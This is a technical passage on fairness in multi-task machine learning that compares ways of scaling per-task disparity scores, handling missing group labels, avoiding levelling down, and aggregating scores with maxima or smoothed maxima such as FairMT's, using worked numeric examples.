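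Errors can also be equal across groups but too large for all of them. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) study a criterion called bounded group loss, which sets a maximum error for each group without comparing the groups. In the example above, the model would exceed a limit of 4 on the mean absolute error for both groups. If no model can meet the limit for some group, they suggest treating this as a sign that the group needs more data or more informative inputs.

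### Putting the scores on one scale

One way to remove the units is to rescale every quantity to the range from 0 to 1, as Agarwal and colleagues do with labels and losses. House values in the Boston data run from about 5 to 50 thousand dollars, so a gap of 0.96 becomes 0.96/45, or 0.021. The result depends on the extreme values, so adding a single house worth 95 thousand dollars would halve it. Ding and colleagues also use a common bounded scale to compare different kinds of output. They require developers to fix the conversion before comparing methods and to use the same conversion for every method. They still report accuracy in each task's own units.

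Rates are already between 0 and 1, but a gap of 0.02 means something different when the rates are 0.90 and 0.88 than when they are 0.03 and 0.01. Buyl and colleagues divide each group's rate by the overall rate and measure how far the result is from 1. Suppose two groups of equal size get positive predictions at rates of 0.50 and 0.30. The overall rate is 0.40, and each group's rate differs from it by 25 per cent. A model that halved both rates would cut the raw gap from 0.20 to 0.10, but the relative difference would still be 25 per cent. This stops a model from appearing fairer merely because it makes fewer positive predictions.

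A third option is to divide each gap by the gap of a separate network trained on that task alone. Wang and colleagues average these ratios in their relative fairness gap. A maximum could use the same ratios, but they are unstable when the separate network's gap is small. On CelebA, the separate network for "smiling" had a false positive gap of 0.0145. If the joint model's gap on that task rose to 0.03, the ratio would be 2.07. The ratio for "attractive" is 1.05, so the maximum would come from "smiling", although the gap on "attractive" is more than nine times as large. If the separate network's gap on "smiling" had been 0.002, the ratio would be 15. This scale also makes existing unfairness the norm, since a gap of 0.27 counts as 1 if the separate network had the same gap.

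Dividing by a tolerance avoids both problems. The score becomes ψ_t/δ_t, where δ_t is the largest disparity score the developer accepts on task t. On every task, a value of 1 is at the limit and a value of 2 is twice the limit. Changing from dollars to thousands of dollars has no effect, because the score and the tolerance change by the same factor. If the scores are squared gaps, the tolerances must be squared too. A gap of 0.10 with a tolerance of 0.05 then gives 4 instead of 2, but 1 still marks the limit.

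The choice of scale can change which task is worst. On the UCI-Adult census data, the joint model of Wang and colleagues had false positive gaps of 0.1205 on income and 0.0738 on capital gains. The tolerances below are invented for illustration.

| Scale | Income | Capital gains | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 0.1205 | 0.0738 | Income |
| Divided by the separate network's gap | 1.00 | 1.12 | Capital gains |
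| Divided by a tolerance of 0.10 on both | 1.21 | 0.74 | Income |
| Divided by tolerances of 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.48 | Capital gains |

With a strict maximum, the penalty would apply only to income in the first and third rows and only to capital gains in the other two. The third and fourth rows also show that setting tolerances still requires judging how much each gap matters, since halving δ_t doubles the task's score, much as doubling a weight would. But people who know the application can discuss a limit on a gap, whereas a ratio to another network gives them little information about harm.

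Some tolerances come from outside the project. Agarwal and colleagues cite US employment guidelines under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The largest acceptable gap is therefore 0.12 when the highest rate is 0.60, but only 0.02 when it is 0.10. Agarwal and colleagues also allow a separate tolerance for each group.

### Missing labels and absent groups

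All of these scores need labelled examples from the groups being compared. Training usually works on small batches, and a batch may have no labels for a task or no members of a group. The facial-behaviour benchmark combines several datasets, so an image with labels for muscle movements may have none for expressions. Hu and colleagues handle this with a mask M_t, which is 1 when an example has a label for task t and 0 otherwise. They also leave out any group with no relevant examples in the batch. If only one group remains, it is its own reference, so its gap is zero. A task whose rare group never appears therefore gets the same score as a perfectly fair task, and an aggregator that acts on the largest score will not select it.

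This can happen in most batches. Suppose a group makes up 2 per cent of the data, half its members have a label for the task, and a tenth of those labels are positive. Only one example in 1,000 can contribute to the group's true positive rate. A batch of 128 examples has an 88 per cent chance of containing no such examples. With 4,096 examples the chance falls to about 2 per cent, but the batch will contain only about four such examples on average.

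Having only a few examples causes the opposite error. Suppose the model finds 80 per cent of the positives in each of two groups, and a batch contains one positive from each. The counted rate in each group is then either 0 or 1, and the two differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The average measured gap is therefore 0.32, even though the model's true gap is zero. Soft rates vary less, but their average gap is also too high, because absolute differences can't be negative and so chance differences don't cancel out. As Buyl and colleagues note, the average violation over batches is not an unbiased estimate of the violation on the full data. Taking the maximum over many tasks makes this worse, because it favours tasks whose scores are high by chance.

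One remedy is to change how batches are formed. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) continues sampling until the batch has at least two members of each group. This stopping rule affects which examples end up in the batch, so the plain average of the prediction loss is biased and needs correction. For true positive rates, the rule would have to apply to the positives of each group on each task. In the example above, finding two from the rare group would take 2,000 draws on average. *FairBatch* (2020) instead adjusts each group's share of the batch during training, raising it for groups on which the model is less accurate. That makes a group less likely to be absent but doesn't guarantee that every task has labels for every group.

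A developer can also keep a running average of each group's rate over many batches. Ding and colleagues smooth the scale estimates in their training method this way. The average lags behind the current model because it includes values from earlier versions, but it prevents one empty batch from turning a large gap into a zero. If a group has never appeared with a label for the task, the accurate entry is "unknown".

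Sometimes a whole task lacks group labels. *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2023) reports that a fairness loss on one task can make another task fairer even when the second has no demographic information. In every setting tested, the joint model was fairer than a single-task model trained without that information, and about as accurate. This helps with training, but computing a disparity score for the second task to check whether the transfer worked still requires group labels for at least a test set.

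### Parity without a shared score

For demographic parity, a developer can avoid comparing tasks altogether. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters*, adjust the predictions of a finished multi-task model one task at a time. (Their first author is not the Hu of *FairMT*.) A Wasserstein barycenter is a kind of average of several distributions, and their method moves every group's predictions onto it. For a person in group s with prediction g, the adjusted prediction is

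Σ_s′ π_s′ Q_s′(F_s(g)).

F_s gives the person's rank within their own group, as the share of the group with predictions at or below g. Q_s′ gives the prediction at the same rank in group s′, and π_s′ is that group's share of the population. Suppose men and women each make up half the population, and the median predicted income is 60 thousand dollars for men and 40 thousand for women. A woman at the women's median and a man at the men's median both get a new prediction of ½ · 40 + ½ · 60 = 50 thousand dollars. The order of people within each group stays the same.

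Hu, Ratz and Charpentier tested this on records of 58,650 Californians, with income and residential mobility as the tasks. For income, the KS gap between men and women fell from 0.109 to 0.018, while the mean squared error (on log income) rose from 0.548 to 0.558. With 95 per cent of the income labels missing from training, the gap still fell from 0.105 to 0.018. The adjustment works with missing labels because it uses only people's inputs and groups, but each group must be large enough for its distribution to be estimated.

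Reducing unfairness can still lower predictive performance more on one task than on another. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, the tasks were to predict reoffending and violent reoffending. The KS gap between race groups fell from 0.289 to about 0.05 on both. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks people, fell by 0.015 for reoffending and by 0.037 for violent reoffending.

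The formula requires each new person's group, which a developer may not have or may not be allowed to use. It also enforces parity on each task separately, so combinations of predictions, such as high income and high mobility, can still be more common in one group. Because it doesn't use the true labels, it can't equalise true positive rates or errors. For those criteria, worst-task training still needs scores that are comparable across tasks.

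## Penalising only the groups that lag behind

A gap measures the difference between groups, not how well the model serves any of them. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 real positives in one group and 70 of 100 in another, so the true positive rates are 0.90 and 0.70. A developer who wants a gap of 0.10 can raise the second rate to 0.80, which cuts the number of missed positives from 40 to 30. Lowering the first rate to 0.80 gives the same gap, but the model then misses 50 positives and neither group is better off. A symmetric penalty, such as the absolute difference between the rates, has the same value in both cases.

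The second route closes a gap by making the better-served group worse off, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down. For false positive rates, levelling down means raising the lower rate. A model could close the gap on "attractive" by wrongly giving the label to more people of the gender that now has the lower rate.

### Why training lowers the leading group

Since the penalty is the same either way, the prediction loss determines how the gap narrows, usually through a mixture of raising the lower rate and lowering the higher one. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the prediction loss grows with the square of the change in each rate. Raising the lower rate by 0.10 adds 0.10² = 0.010 to the loss. Moving both rates by 0.05 adds half as much, 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, so training ends at 0.85 and 0.75.

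Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain where these losses in accuracy come from. In every group, the classifier is unsure about some people. Switching its decisions on them changes the group's rate but hardly affects accuracy, because many of those decisions were wrong. Closing the whole gap by raising only the lagging group's rate means also switching decisions the classifier was more confident about, and more of those were right.

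They illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first mark more borderline Black patients as high risk. This causes false alarms, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. If a gap remains when any more false alarms would be unacceptable, the developers can close it by marking some white patients as low risk, but this leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patients.

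Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses for one group that do not help the other. Their objection does not apply when a hospital has only 100 scans to offer, because lowering one group's scan rate frees scans for the other.

### Levelling down in trained models

In image models, fairness methods can make every group worse off. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing methods on CelebA, with "Male" as the sensitive attribute, and averaged the results over 13 labels. The methods included oversampling, adversarial training and penalties on the gap between groups, and some of the networks were multi-task models. All the methods lowered accuracy for both the better-served and the worse-served group, and the gaps shrank because the better-served group lost more.

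They explain that a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly. Its true positive rate on those images is close to 1 in every group, so a penalty computed on them has almost nothing to correct. The gap between groups on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group, which the penalty does not measure. A method can still shrink that gap by making the network worse overall, since a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates in all groups.

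More varied training images worked better. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to create new faces, mostly for the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out data. With 10,000 training images and 32 labels, accuracy for the worse-served gender rose from 85.7 to 85.9 per cent, while the gap in true positive rate grew from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points. A developer who compared only the gaps would have rejected this model. But the gain in accuracy is small, and in the 13-label test the same approach lowered true positive rates.

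A later comparison supports this. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that well-tuned ordinary training often matches specialised fairness methods. A general-purpose augmentation method improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets, while methods that add a fairness penalty showed marked trade-offs.

On tabular data, one group usually gains while the other loses. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods to 32 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and model, which gave 256 cases.

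| Change in true positive rate | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Significant rise | 7.4% of cases | 55.5% of cases |
| No significant change | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| Significant fall | 50.8% | 4.3% |

One of the eight methods gives more weight to training examples from under-represented combinations of group and label. On average it raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate from 0.605 to 0.661 and lowered the privileged group's from 0.704 to 0.646, leaving the unprivileged group with the higher rate. Chen and colleagues contrast these results with levelling down, a term they use only for cases where the unprivileged group gains nothing. They suggest that their results differ from those for image models because their models did not fit the training data perfectly. The average training error was 9 per cent, so the fairness methods still had errors to correct.

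Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same mixture with the example code of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They ran Fairlearn with three separate constraints on the UCI-Adult census data, and each constraint raised the lagging group's rate and lowered the leading group's. They point out that readers usually can't see this because reports give only the difference between the groups, not the two rates.

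Levelling down can also satisfy a legal requirement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta introduced under a settlement to show ads for opportunities such as jobs more evenly across groups. The system reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

### The one-sided gap

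Hu and colleagues designed the disparity scores in *FairMT* to avoid levelling down. For the true positive rate, they take the highest rate among the groups in the batch as a reference,

τ_t = max_g TPR_g,t,

and give each group the gap

[τ_t − TPR_g,t]₊.

The plus sign on the brackets means that a negative result counts as zero. If the rates are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the reference is 0.90 and the gaps are 0, 0.10 and 0.20. The score is the largest gap squared, 0.04. Hu and colleagues describe this as a penalty on lagging groups but not on the leading one.

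The formula alone does not achieve this. No group can have a rate above the highest rate, so τ_t − TPR_g,t is never negative and the brackets change nothing. The group with the largest gap is always the one with the lowest rate, so

max_g [τ_t − TPR_g,t]₊ = max_g TPR_g,t − min_g TPR_g,t.

This is the ordinary gap between the highest and lowest rates. In the example, either lowering the best group's rate from 0.90 to 0.80 or raising the worst group's rate from 0.70 to 0.80 reduces the gap from 0.20 to 0.10.

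Any one-sidedness has to come from how training computes the gradient. If a is the highest rate and b is the lowest, the score is (a − b)². Its derivative is 2(a − b) with respect to a and −2(a − b) with respect to b. At a = 0.90 and b = 0.70 these are 0.4 and −0.4, so a training step pushes the leading group down as hard as it pushes the lagging group up. If the software is instead told to treat a as a constant, an operation often called stop-gradient or detaching, the derivative with respect to a becomes zero and only the push on the lagging group remains.

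*FairMT* does not state in its main text whether the reference is a constant in this sense. Read literally, its update formulas use the gradient of the whole combined disparity, including the reference. Hu and colleagues promised to release their code once the paper is accepted, and in March 2026 the paper's only listed version was still the first, from November 2025. The main results don't answer the question either, because they include overall accuracy and the gaps but not each group's rates. Anyone who reimplements the method should detach the reference explicitly.

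The difference is easiest to see with error rates. Let groups A and B each make up half the data, with errors e_A and e_B, and let B have the higher error. Adding λ times the gap to the average error gives

½ e_A + ½ e_B + λ(e_B − e_A) = (½ − λ) e_A + (½ + λ) e_B.

At λ = 0.3, group A has a positive weight of 0.2, so training still pushes its errors down, but less strongly than before. At λ = 0.6, the weight is −0.1, so extra errors on group A lower the objective. If e_A is treated as a constant inside the gap, group A keeps its full weight of ½ for any λ, and group B still has ½ + λ.

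### What a fixed reference leaves unprotected

Both groups pass through the same encoder and task head, so a change made for one group also affects the other. Suppose raising one encoder parameter by one unit increases the lagging group's true positive rate by 0.05 and decreases the leading group's by 0.03. The detached penalty raises the parameter because its gradient flows only through the lagging group's rate. After a one-unit increase, the leading group's rate has fallen to 0.87 and the lagging group's has risen to 0.75. The gap has shrunk by 0.08, of which 0.03 comes from the leading group's decline. The prediction loss counteracts this change only to the extent that the change makes the model's predictions worse on average.

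At the next step, the highest rate is 0.87, so the lagging group has a lower standard to reach. The multiplier on the fairness constraint has a similar weakness because it rises or falls with the value of the disparity, which is symmetric even when the gradient is not. If the leading group gets worse for any reason, the constraint becomes easier to meet and the multiplier falls.

The reference can also be wrong by chance. If a small group has one real positive in the batch and the model gives that person a probability of 0.99, the reference for every other group becomes 0.99, and this single example leads to a large penalty.

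To avoid a moving standard, the developer could use a fixed number, such as the best rate of an earlier model. If that rate was 0.90, the penalty for each group would be based on [0.90 − TPR_g]₊. The brackets have an effect here, because a group can exceed 0.90 and then incurs no penalty. If the leading group slips to 0.87, it has its own shortfall of 0.03. But the penalty must add up the groups' shortfalls or limit each one separately, because a maximum over groups would include only the lagging group's shortfall of 0.15.

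Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend constraints of this form, which they call minimum rate constraints. Each group's rate must reach a stated minimum, so making the leading group worse can never help to satisfy the constraints. A minimum true positive rate must still be combined with a limit on false positives or overall error, because a model that always answers "yes" has a true positive rate of 1 in every group.

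For more complete protection, Chen and colleagues applied MirrorFair, the method that earlier work had found best, only to the unprivileged group and kept the original model's predictions for the privileged group. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, this gave the privileged group a higher true positive rate in 16 of the 32 tasks and a lower one in one. The unprivileged group's rate was statistically unchanged in 31 tasks, and accuracy was unchanged in 28. Yet the gap in true positive rate between the groups was significantly larger in seven tasks and smaller in two, so a developer who ranked the models by this gap would tend to prefer applying MirrorFair to everyone, which serves the privileged group worse.

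This approach needs each person's group at prediction time and both the original and the adjusted model. A developer who cannot use the group at that stage has to address fairness during training.

### Minimising the worst group's error

Another way to avoid levelling down is to drop the gap and score the model by the error of its worst-served group. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, and Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, study this rule, which chooses the model h that minimises

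max_g Err_g(h).

If two groups have errors of 0.10 and 0.30, the score is 0.30. Raising the first group's error to 0.20 halves the gap but leaves the score at 0.30, and raising it past 0.30 makes the score worse. The score improves only if the second group's error falls.

Minimising only the maximum error would still allow a group's error to rise needlessly from 0.10 to 0.20. Martinez and colleagues rule this out by also requiring the model to be Pareto optimal, with each group's error as a separate objective. Diana and colleagues offer a version that minimises average error subject to a limit γ on each group's error (bounded group loss), which also removes the reason to raise a group's error needlessly.

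Strict equality can never give any group a lower error than the minimax rule does, as long as both rules choose from the same set of models. If a model has the same error e in every group, its worst-group error is e. The minimax model's worst-group error is then at most e, so none of its groups has an error above e. Martinez and colleagues add that if a policy demands equal errors, a developer can start from the minimax model and worsen the better-served groups until they match the worst. The result is at least as good for every group as any model trained directly for equality.

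Diana and colleagues compared the two rules on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, with groups defined by race and by sex. Group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325 for the minimax model and from 0.38 to 0.39 for the equal-error model, so even the worst-served group did worse when errors had to be equal. On a bicycle-rental dataset with seasons as groups, requiring equal errors raised the errors for winter and autumn and lowered none. These errors were measured on the training data, so they show which model each rule selects, but the differences on new data could be smaller or larger.

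The training procedures differ in the same way as the two versions of the gap. To enforce a limit γ, Diana and colleagues minimise

Σ (p_g + λ_g) Err_g,

where p_g is the group's share of the data and λ_g ≥ 0 rises while the group's error is above γ. No weight is ever negative, whereas they note that algorithms for equal errors generally need negative weights. For two groups, these are the same weights that the detached gap gave above, ½ for the leading group and ½ + λ for the lagging one. A detached gap therefore pushes the model in the same direction as a limit on the worst group's error. The two differ in when they stop: the gap penalty stops once the groups are close together, and the limit stops once each group's error is low enough.

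Extra weight on a lagging group can still harm a leading one through the shared parameters. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) proves that putting more weight on fairness never lowers any group's acceptance rate under a worst-group rule, but can under a gap rule. In that model, however, each group's loss depends only on its own acceptance threshold, so the guarantee does not extend to a network that all groups share.

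### What remains unequal

Minimax training can leave large gaps. In tests by Martinez and colleagues on the UCI-Adult dataset, ordinary logistic regression predicted income correctly for 92.3 per cent of women and 80.5 per cent of men. The minimax version scored 91.9 and 81.0 per cent, leaving a gap of 10.9 percentage points. Men's incomes may be harder to predict from these data, in which case only better inputs would close the gap without lowering accuracy for women.

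A second test, on predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, shows that closing the remaining gap can have drawbacks. Martinez and colleagues divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and survival. For patients who died, accuracy is the share of deaths that the model predicted.

| Training | Accuracy over all patients | Average over groups | Worst group | Largest difference |
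|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Groups sampled equally | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The minimax model lowered accuracy over all patients by 13 percentage points but raised it by more than 53 points for the worst-served group. The equalising step then lowered the average over groups by six points without improving the worst group's accuracy. Much of the remaining 11.4-point difference is probably chance variation between the five test splits, since the average over groups is almost the same as the worst group's accuracy.

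With only two groups, the minimax model also has the smallest gap among Pareto-optimal models, so the two rules conflict only when the gap rule selects a model that isn't Pareto-optimal. With three or more groups, they can disagree even among Pareto-optimal models. Suppose one model has errors of 0.10, 0.28 and 0.30, and another has 0.20, 0.20 and 0.32. Neither dominates the other. The gap rule selects the second model because its gap is 0.12 rather than 0.20, while the minimax rule selects the first because its largest error is lower.

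Minimax also needs an error measure that a trivial model cannot satisfy. Diana and colleagues point out that a model which always answers "no" has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so they limit the false positive rate and minimise overall error. On COMPAS, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Limiting the rate to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and limiting it to zero gave 0.44.

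Zietlow and colleagues dealt with this by treating each combination of gender and true label as a group, so that missed positives and false alarms both counted. With 160,000 training images, adding generated faces for the group with the lowest accuracy raised that group's accuracy from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent. The gap in true positive rate between genders also fell, from 22.0 to 12.3 points, although the method did not target it. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

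### Choosing between the rules

The worst group's error is the better target when accurate predictions are valuable in themselves and making them worse for one group does not help another. Medical screening is the clearest case. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of abuse, where most of those affected are disadvantaged and a worse prediction for any of them does harm without helping anyone else.

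Penalising the gap between groups is more suitable when people compete for a fixed number of places. If an employer can interview only 50 applicants, a higher selection rate for one group lowers another's chances, so the relative rates are what matter. Penalising the gap in selection rates also makes sense when the developer distrusts the labels, which Martinez and colleagues assume to be free of discrimination.

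Scoring each task in a multi-task model by its worst group's error also mixes unfairness with difficulty. Suppose one task has an error of 0.30 in both groups and another has errors of 0.02 and 0.15. Taking the maximum over tasks selects the first, even though it has no gap between groups. Dividing each score by its task's tolerance corrects this. With tolerances of 0.35 and 0.05, the scores become 0.86 and 3, so the second task is the worst. Dividing by tolerance also lets a developer use a gap on some tasks and a worst-group error on others.

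## Combining the scores: maximum, smoothed maximum or separate limits

Suppose a model has three tasks with disparity scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, already on a common scale. An aggregator combines these scores into the single number that training reduces. Its slope with respect to each score determines how strongly training acts to reduce that score. The sum has the same slope for all three tasks, while the maximum has a slope of 1 for the task scoring 0.30 and 0 for the other two. Most other aggregators fall between the sum and the maximum.

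### Six aggregators on the same scores

The third column of the table shows how each aggregator divides its pressure among the tasks. The last column gives the highest score one task could have and still pass if the other two were perfectly fair. The limit is set so that a model scoring 0.10 on every task just passes.

| Aggregator | Value | Share of the pressure | Highest score on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
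| Sum | 0.42 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2-norm | 0.317 | 0.71, 0.24, 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Log-sum-exp, μ = 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Average of the worst two | 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.20 |
| *FairMT*'s Φ, μ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.13 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.10 |

Only the maximum holds every task to 0.10 while accepting every model that stays within that limit. During training, however, it penalizes only the task with the highest score. If two tasks have scores of 0.201 and 0.200, a tiny change can shift the whole penalty from one to the other. The smoother aggregators spread the penalty across tasks with similar scores, but they let one task go somewhat above the limit.

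The **p-norm** is (Σ ψ_t^p)^(1/p). It equals the sum when p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. Each task's share of the pressure is proportional to ψ_t^(p−1), so with p = 4 the worst task in the example gets 96 per cent. If the limit is set so that all T tasks can score δ, a single task can reach T^(1/p) δ if the others score zero. With p = 2 this is the δ√T found earlier for squared gaps. With p = 8 and 29 tasks, it is only 1.5δ.

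**Log-sum-exp**, μ ln Σ exp(ψ_t/μ), gets closer to the maximum as μ shrinks. It is never below the maximum, so a limit on it also holds for every task. It is also never more than μ ln T above the maximum, as *SIMS* (2026) notes for task losses. But a perfectly fair model gets μ ln T instead of zero, so no model can meet a limit below that value, which is 0.11 for three tasks and μ = 0.1.

Adding tasks also reduces the share of weight that log-sum-exp gives the worst task. If one task has a score of 0.30 and 28 others have 0.02, the worst task gets only 37 per cent of the weight with μ = 0.1, but over 99 per cent with μ = 0.03. A developer who adds tasks should therefore lower μ.

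The **average of the worst k tasks** uses only the k largest scores and weights them equally, so one task's score can reach k times the tolerance.

### From average loss to largest loss

The idea of replacing an average over tasks with a maximum predates the work on group fairness. Mehta, Lee and Gray (2012) applied it to prediction losses in *Minimax Multi-Task Learning and a Generalized Loss-Compositional Paradigm for MTL*. In their example, a company predicts how listeners will rate songs, and each listener is a task. Minimising the average loss can leave a few listeners with very bad predictions, so they proposed minimising the largest loss instead. They treated the two rules as the 1-norm and the infinity-norm of the list of losses, with other p-norms in between.

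They also saw a problem with the strict maximum. A few tasks may be so hard that their loss cannot fall below some level. In the three-score example, suppose the score of 0.30 can't be reduced. The maximum then stays at 0.30 whether the second task has a score of 0.02 or 0.29, so training has no reason to improve it. Their remedy is to minimise

min over b ≥ 0 of [ b + (1/α) Σ max(0, ψ_t − b) ],

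written here with disparity scores in place of losses. The number b acts as a soft maximum, and scores above it count at a rate of 1/α. When α is a whole number k, the expression equals the average of the worst k scores. With α = 2, for example, b = 0.10 gives 0.10 + 0.20/2 = 0.20. Half the pressure now falls on the second task, where it can do some good.

Mehta and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the maximum when a developer will later add tasks to the same shared representation. Suppose a fifth of all possible tasks would have a loss above some level. The chance that 29 tasks drawn at random all stay below it is 0.8^29, or about 0.2 per cent. If all 29 stay below it, the share of tasks above that level is probably smaller than a fifth. A low average is weaker evidence because it can include a few very high losses. The same reasoning works for disparity scores, provided the new tasks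 resemble the old ones. Developers rarely choose tasks at random, so this justifies modest confidence at most.

Their experiments, all with convex models, gave mixed results. On exam scores from London, with each school as a task, they tried versions that relaxed the maximum for roughly the hardest 10 or 20 per cent of schools. In almost all settings, these versions had a lower worst-school error on new data than training on the average loss. On ratings of personal computers by 189 people, training on the average loss gave the lowest worst-person error. Minimising the largest training loss therefore does not always minimise the largest loss on new data. Disparity scores are likely to have this problem too, since they often depend on small groups.

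### Deriving the aggregator in FairMT

The maximum can be written as the largest weighted average that any choice of task weights can produce:

max_t ψ_t = max over w of Σ w_t ψ_t,

where the weights w_t are non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all such weights is called the simplex. The best choice puts the whole weight on the worst task. In *FairMT*, Hu and colleagues make this choice less extreme by subtracting a term that grows as the weights become more concentrated:

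Φ(ψ) = max over w in the simplex of [ w·ψ − (μ/2)‖w‖² ].

Here w·ψ means Σ w_t ψ_t, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 when one task has all the weight and 1/T when all T tasks have equal weight. The method is called Asymmetric Heterogeneous Fairness Disparity Aggregation, or AHFDA. The smoothing is a standard tool. *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (2018) describes a general smoothed maximum in which an entropy term gives log-sum-exp and a squared norm gives weights that can be exactly zero.

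To find the best weights, complete the square:

w·ψ − (μ/2)‖w‖² = ‖ψ‖²/(2μ) − (μ/2)‖w − ψ/μ‖².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on w, so the best weights are the point of the simplex closest to ψ/μ, which is the projection of ψ/μ onto the simplex.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, derive this point from the standard conditions for a constrained minimum. Let τ be the multiplier for the requirement that the weights add up to 1, and β_t ≥ 0 the multiplier for w_t ≥ 0. At the minimum,

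w_t − ψ_t/μ + τ − β_t = 0 and β_t w_t = 0.

If w_t is positive, β_t must be zero, so w_t = ψ_t/μ − τ. If w_t is zero, then ψ_t/μ − τ = −β_t, which is zero or negative. One formula covers both cases:

w_t = max(0, ψ_t/μ − τ).

Only τ is still unknown. If the k tasks with the largest scores have positive weights, those weights add up to 1 when

τ = (1/k)(Σ ψ_t/μ − 1), with the sum over those k tasks.

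To find k, we sort the scores from largest to smallest and compute τ from the top one, the top two and so on. k is the largest number of tasks for which the last one included still gets a positive weight. With μ = 0.3, the scaled scores ψ_t/μ are 1, 0.333 and 0.067. Using two tasks gives τ = 0.167 and a weight of 0.167 for the second task. Using all three gives τ = 0.133, which would make the third weight negative. So k = 2, and the weights are 0.833, 0.167 and 0.

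| μ | Scaled scores | τ | Weights | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3, 1, 0.2 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.3 | 1, 0.333, 0.067 | 0.167 | 0.833, 0.167, 0 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.04 | −0.053 | 0.653, 0.253, 0.093 | 0.098 |

Training needs the gradient of Φ with respect to the model's parameters, which is

∇Φ = Σ w_t ∇ψ_t.

Although the weights depend on the scores, the derivative of Φ has no extra term for the change in the weights. The weights are already at a maximum, and a small move away from a maximum has no first-order effect. For example, with μ = 0.3, raising the first score from 0.30 to 0.31 raises Φ by 0.0084, close to the 0.0083 expected from the weight of 0.833. Software can therefore compute the weights, treat them as constants and train on the weighted sum of the scores.

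### What the smoothing gives up

A limit on Φ is weaker than the same limit on the worst task. Putting all the weight on the worst task is one of the allowed choices, so

Φ ≥ max_t ψ_t − μ/2.

The limit Φ ≤ ε therefore guarantees only that max_t ψ_t ≤ ε + μ/2. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026), which uses the same smoothing to plan the paths of machines, adds that Φ is at most the maximum minus μ/(2T). The gap reaches μ/2 when the worst score exceeds the next one by at least μ, so Φ understates the maximum most when one task is much less fair than the rest. With μ = 0.5, the example model has Φ = 0.098 and meets a limit of 0.10, although its worst score is 0.30.

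The disparity scores in *FairMT* are squared gaps, which makes the effect easy to underestimate. If one of three tasks has a gap of 0.19 and the other two have none, the scores are 0.036, 0 and 0. With μ = 0.1, Φ is slightly below zero, so the model would meet a limit of ε = 0, even though that limit appears to require perfect fairness.

A developer can restore the guarantee by setting ε = δ − μ/2, but this excludes some acceptable models. For three tasks with δ = 0.10 and μ = 0.1, a model with equal scores on all tasks would need scores of at most 0.067. With μ = 0.02, the limit would be 0.093. The guarantee therefore excludes few acceptable models when μ is small relative to the tolerance.

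The choice of μ also affects a claim that Hu and colleagues make for their aggregator, that tasks with almost no unfairness get zero weight. From the formula for the weights, the least unfair task gets zero weight only if

Σ (ψ_t − ψ_min) ≥ μ,

where ψ_min is its score. In the example the sum is 0.28 + 0.08 = 0.36. The third task has no weight when μ is 0.3 but a weight of 0.093 when μ is 0.5. Even a perfectly fair task gets some weight if the other scores add up to less than μ. In practice this may do little harm, because the slope of a squared gap is close to zero when the gap is small. The larger cost is that the worst task gets less weight.

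That cost grows as training succeeds. When all the weights are positive, they are

w_t = 1/T + (ψ_t − ψ̄)/μ,

where ψ̄ is the average score. Putting these weights into the definition gives

Φ = ψ̄ + (1/(2μ)) Σ (ψ_t − ψ̄)² − μ/(2T).

This is the average plus a term that grows with the variance of the scores, minus a constant. For μ = 0.5 it gives 0.140 + 0.042 − 0.083 = 0.098, as in the table. When all the scores shrink by the same factor, the variance term shrinks faster than the average, so Φ behaves more and more like an average. With μ = 0.3, the weights change as follows.

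| Scores | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.833, 0.167, 0 |
| 0.15, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.600, 0.267, 0.133 |
| 0.03, 0.01, 0.002 | 0.387, 0.320, 0.293 |

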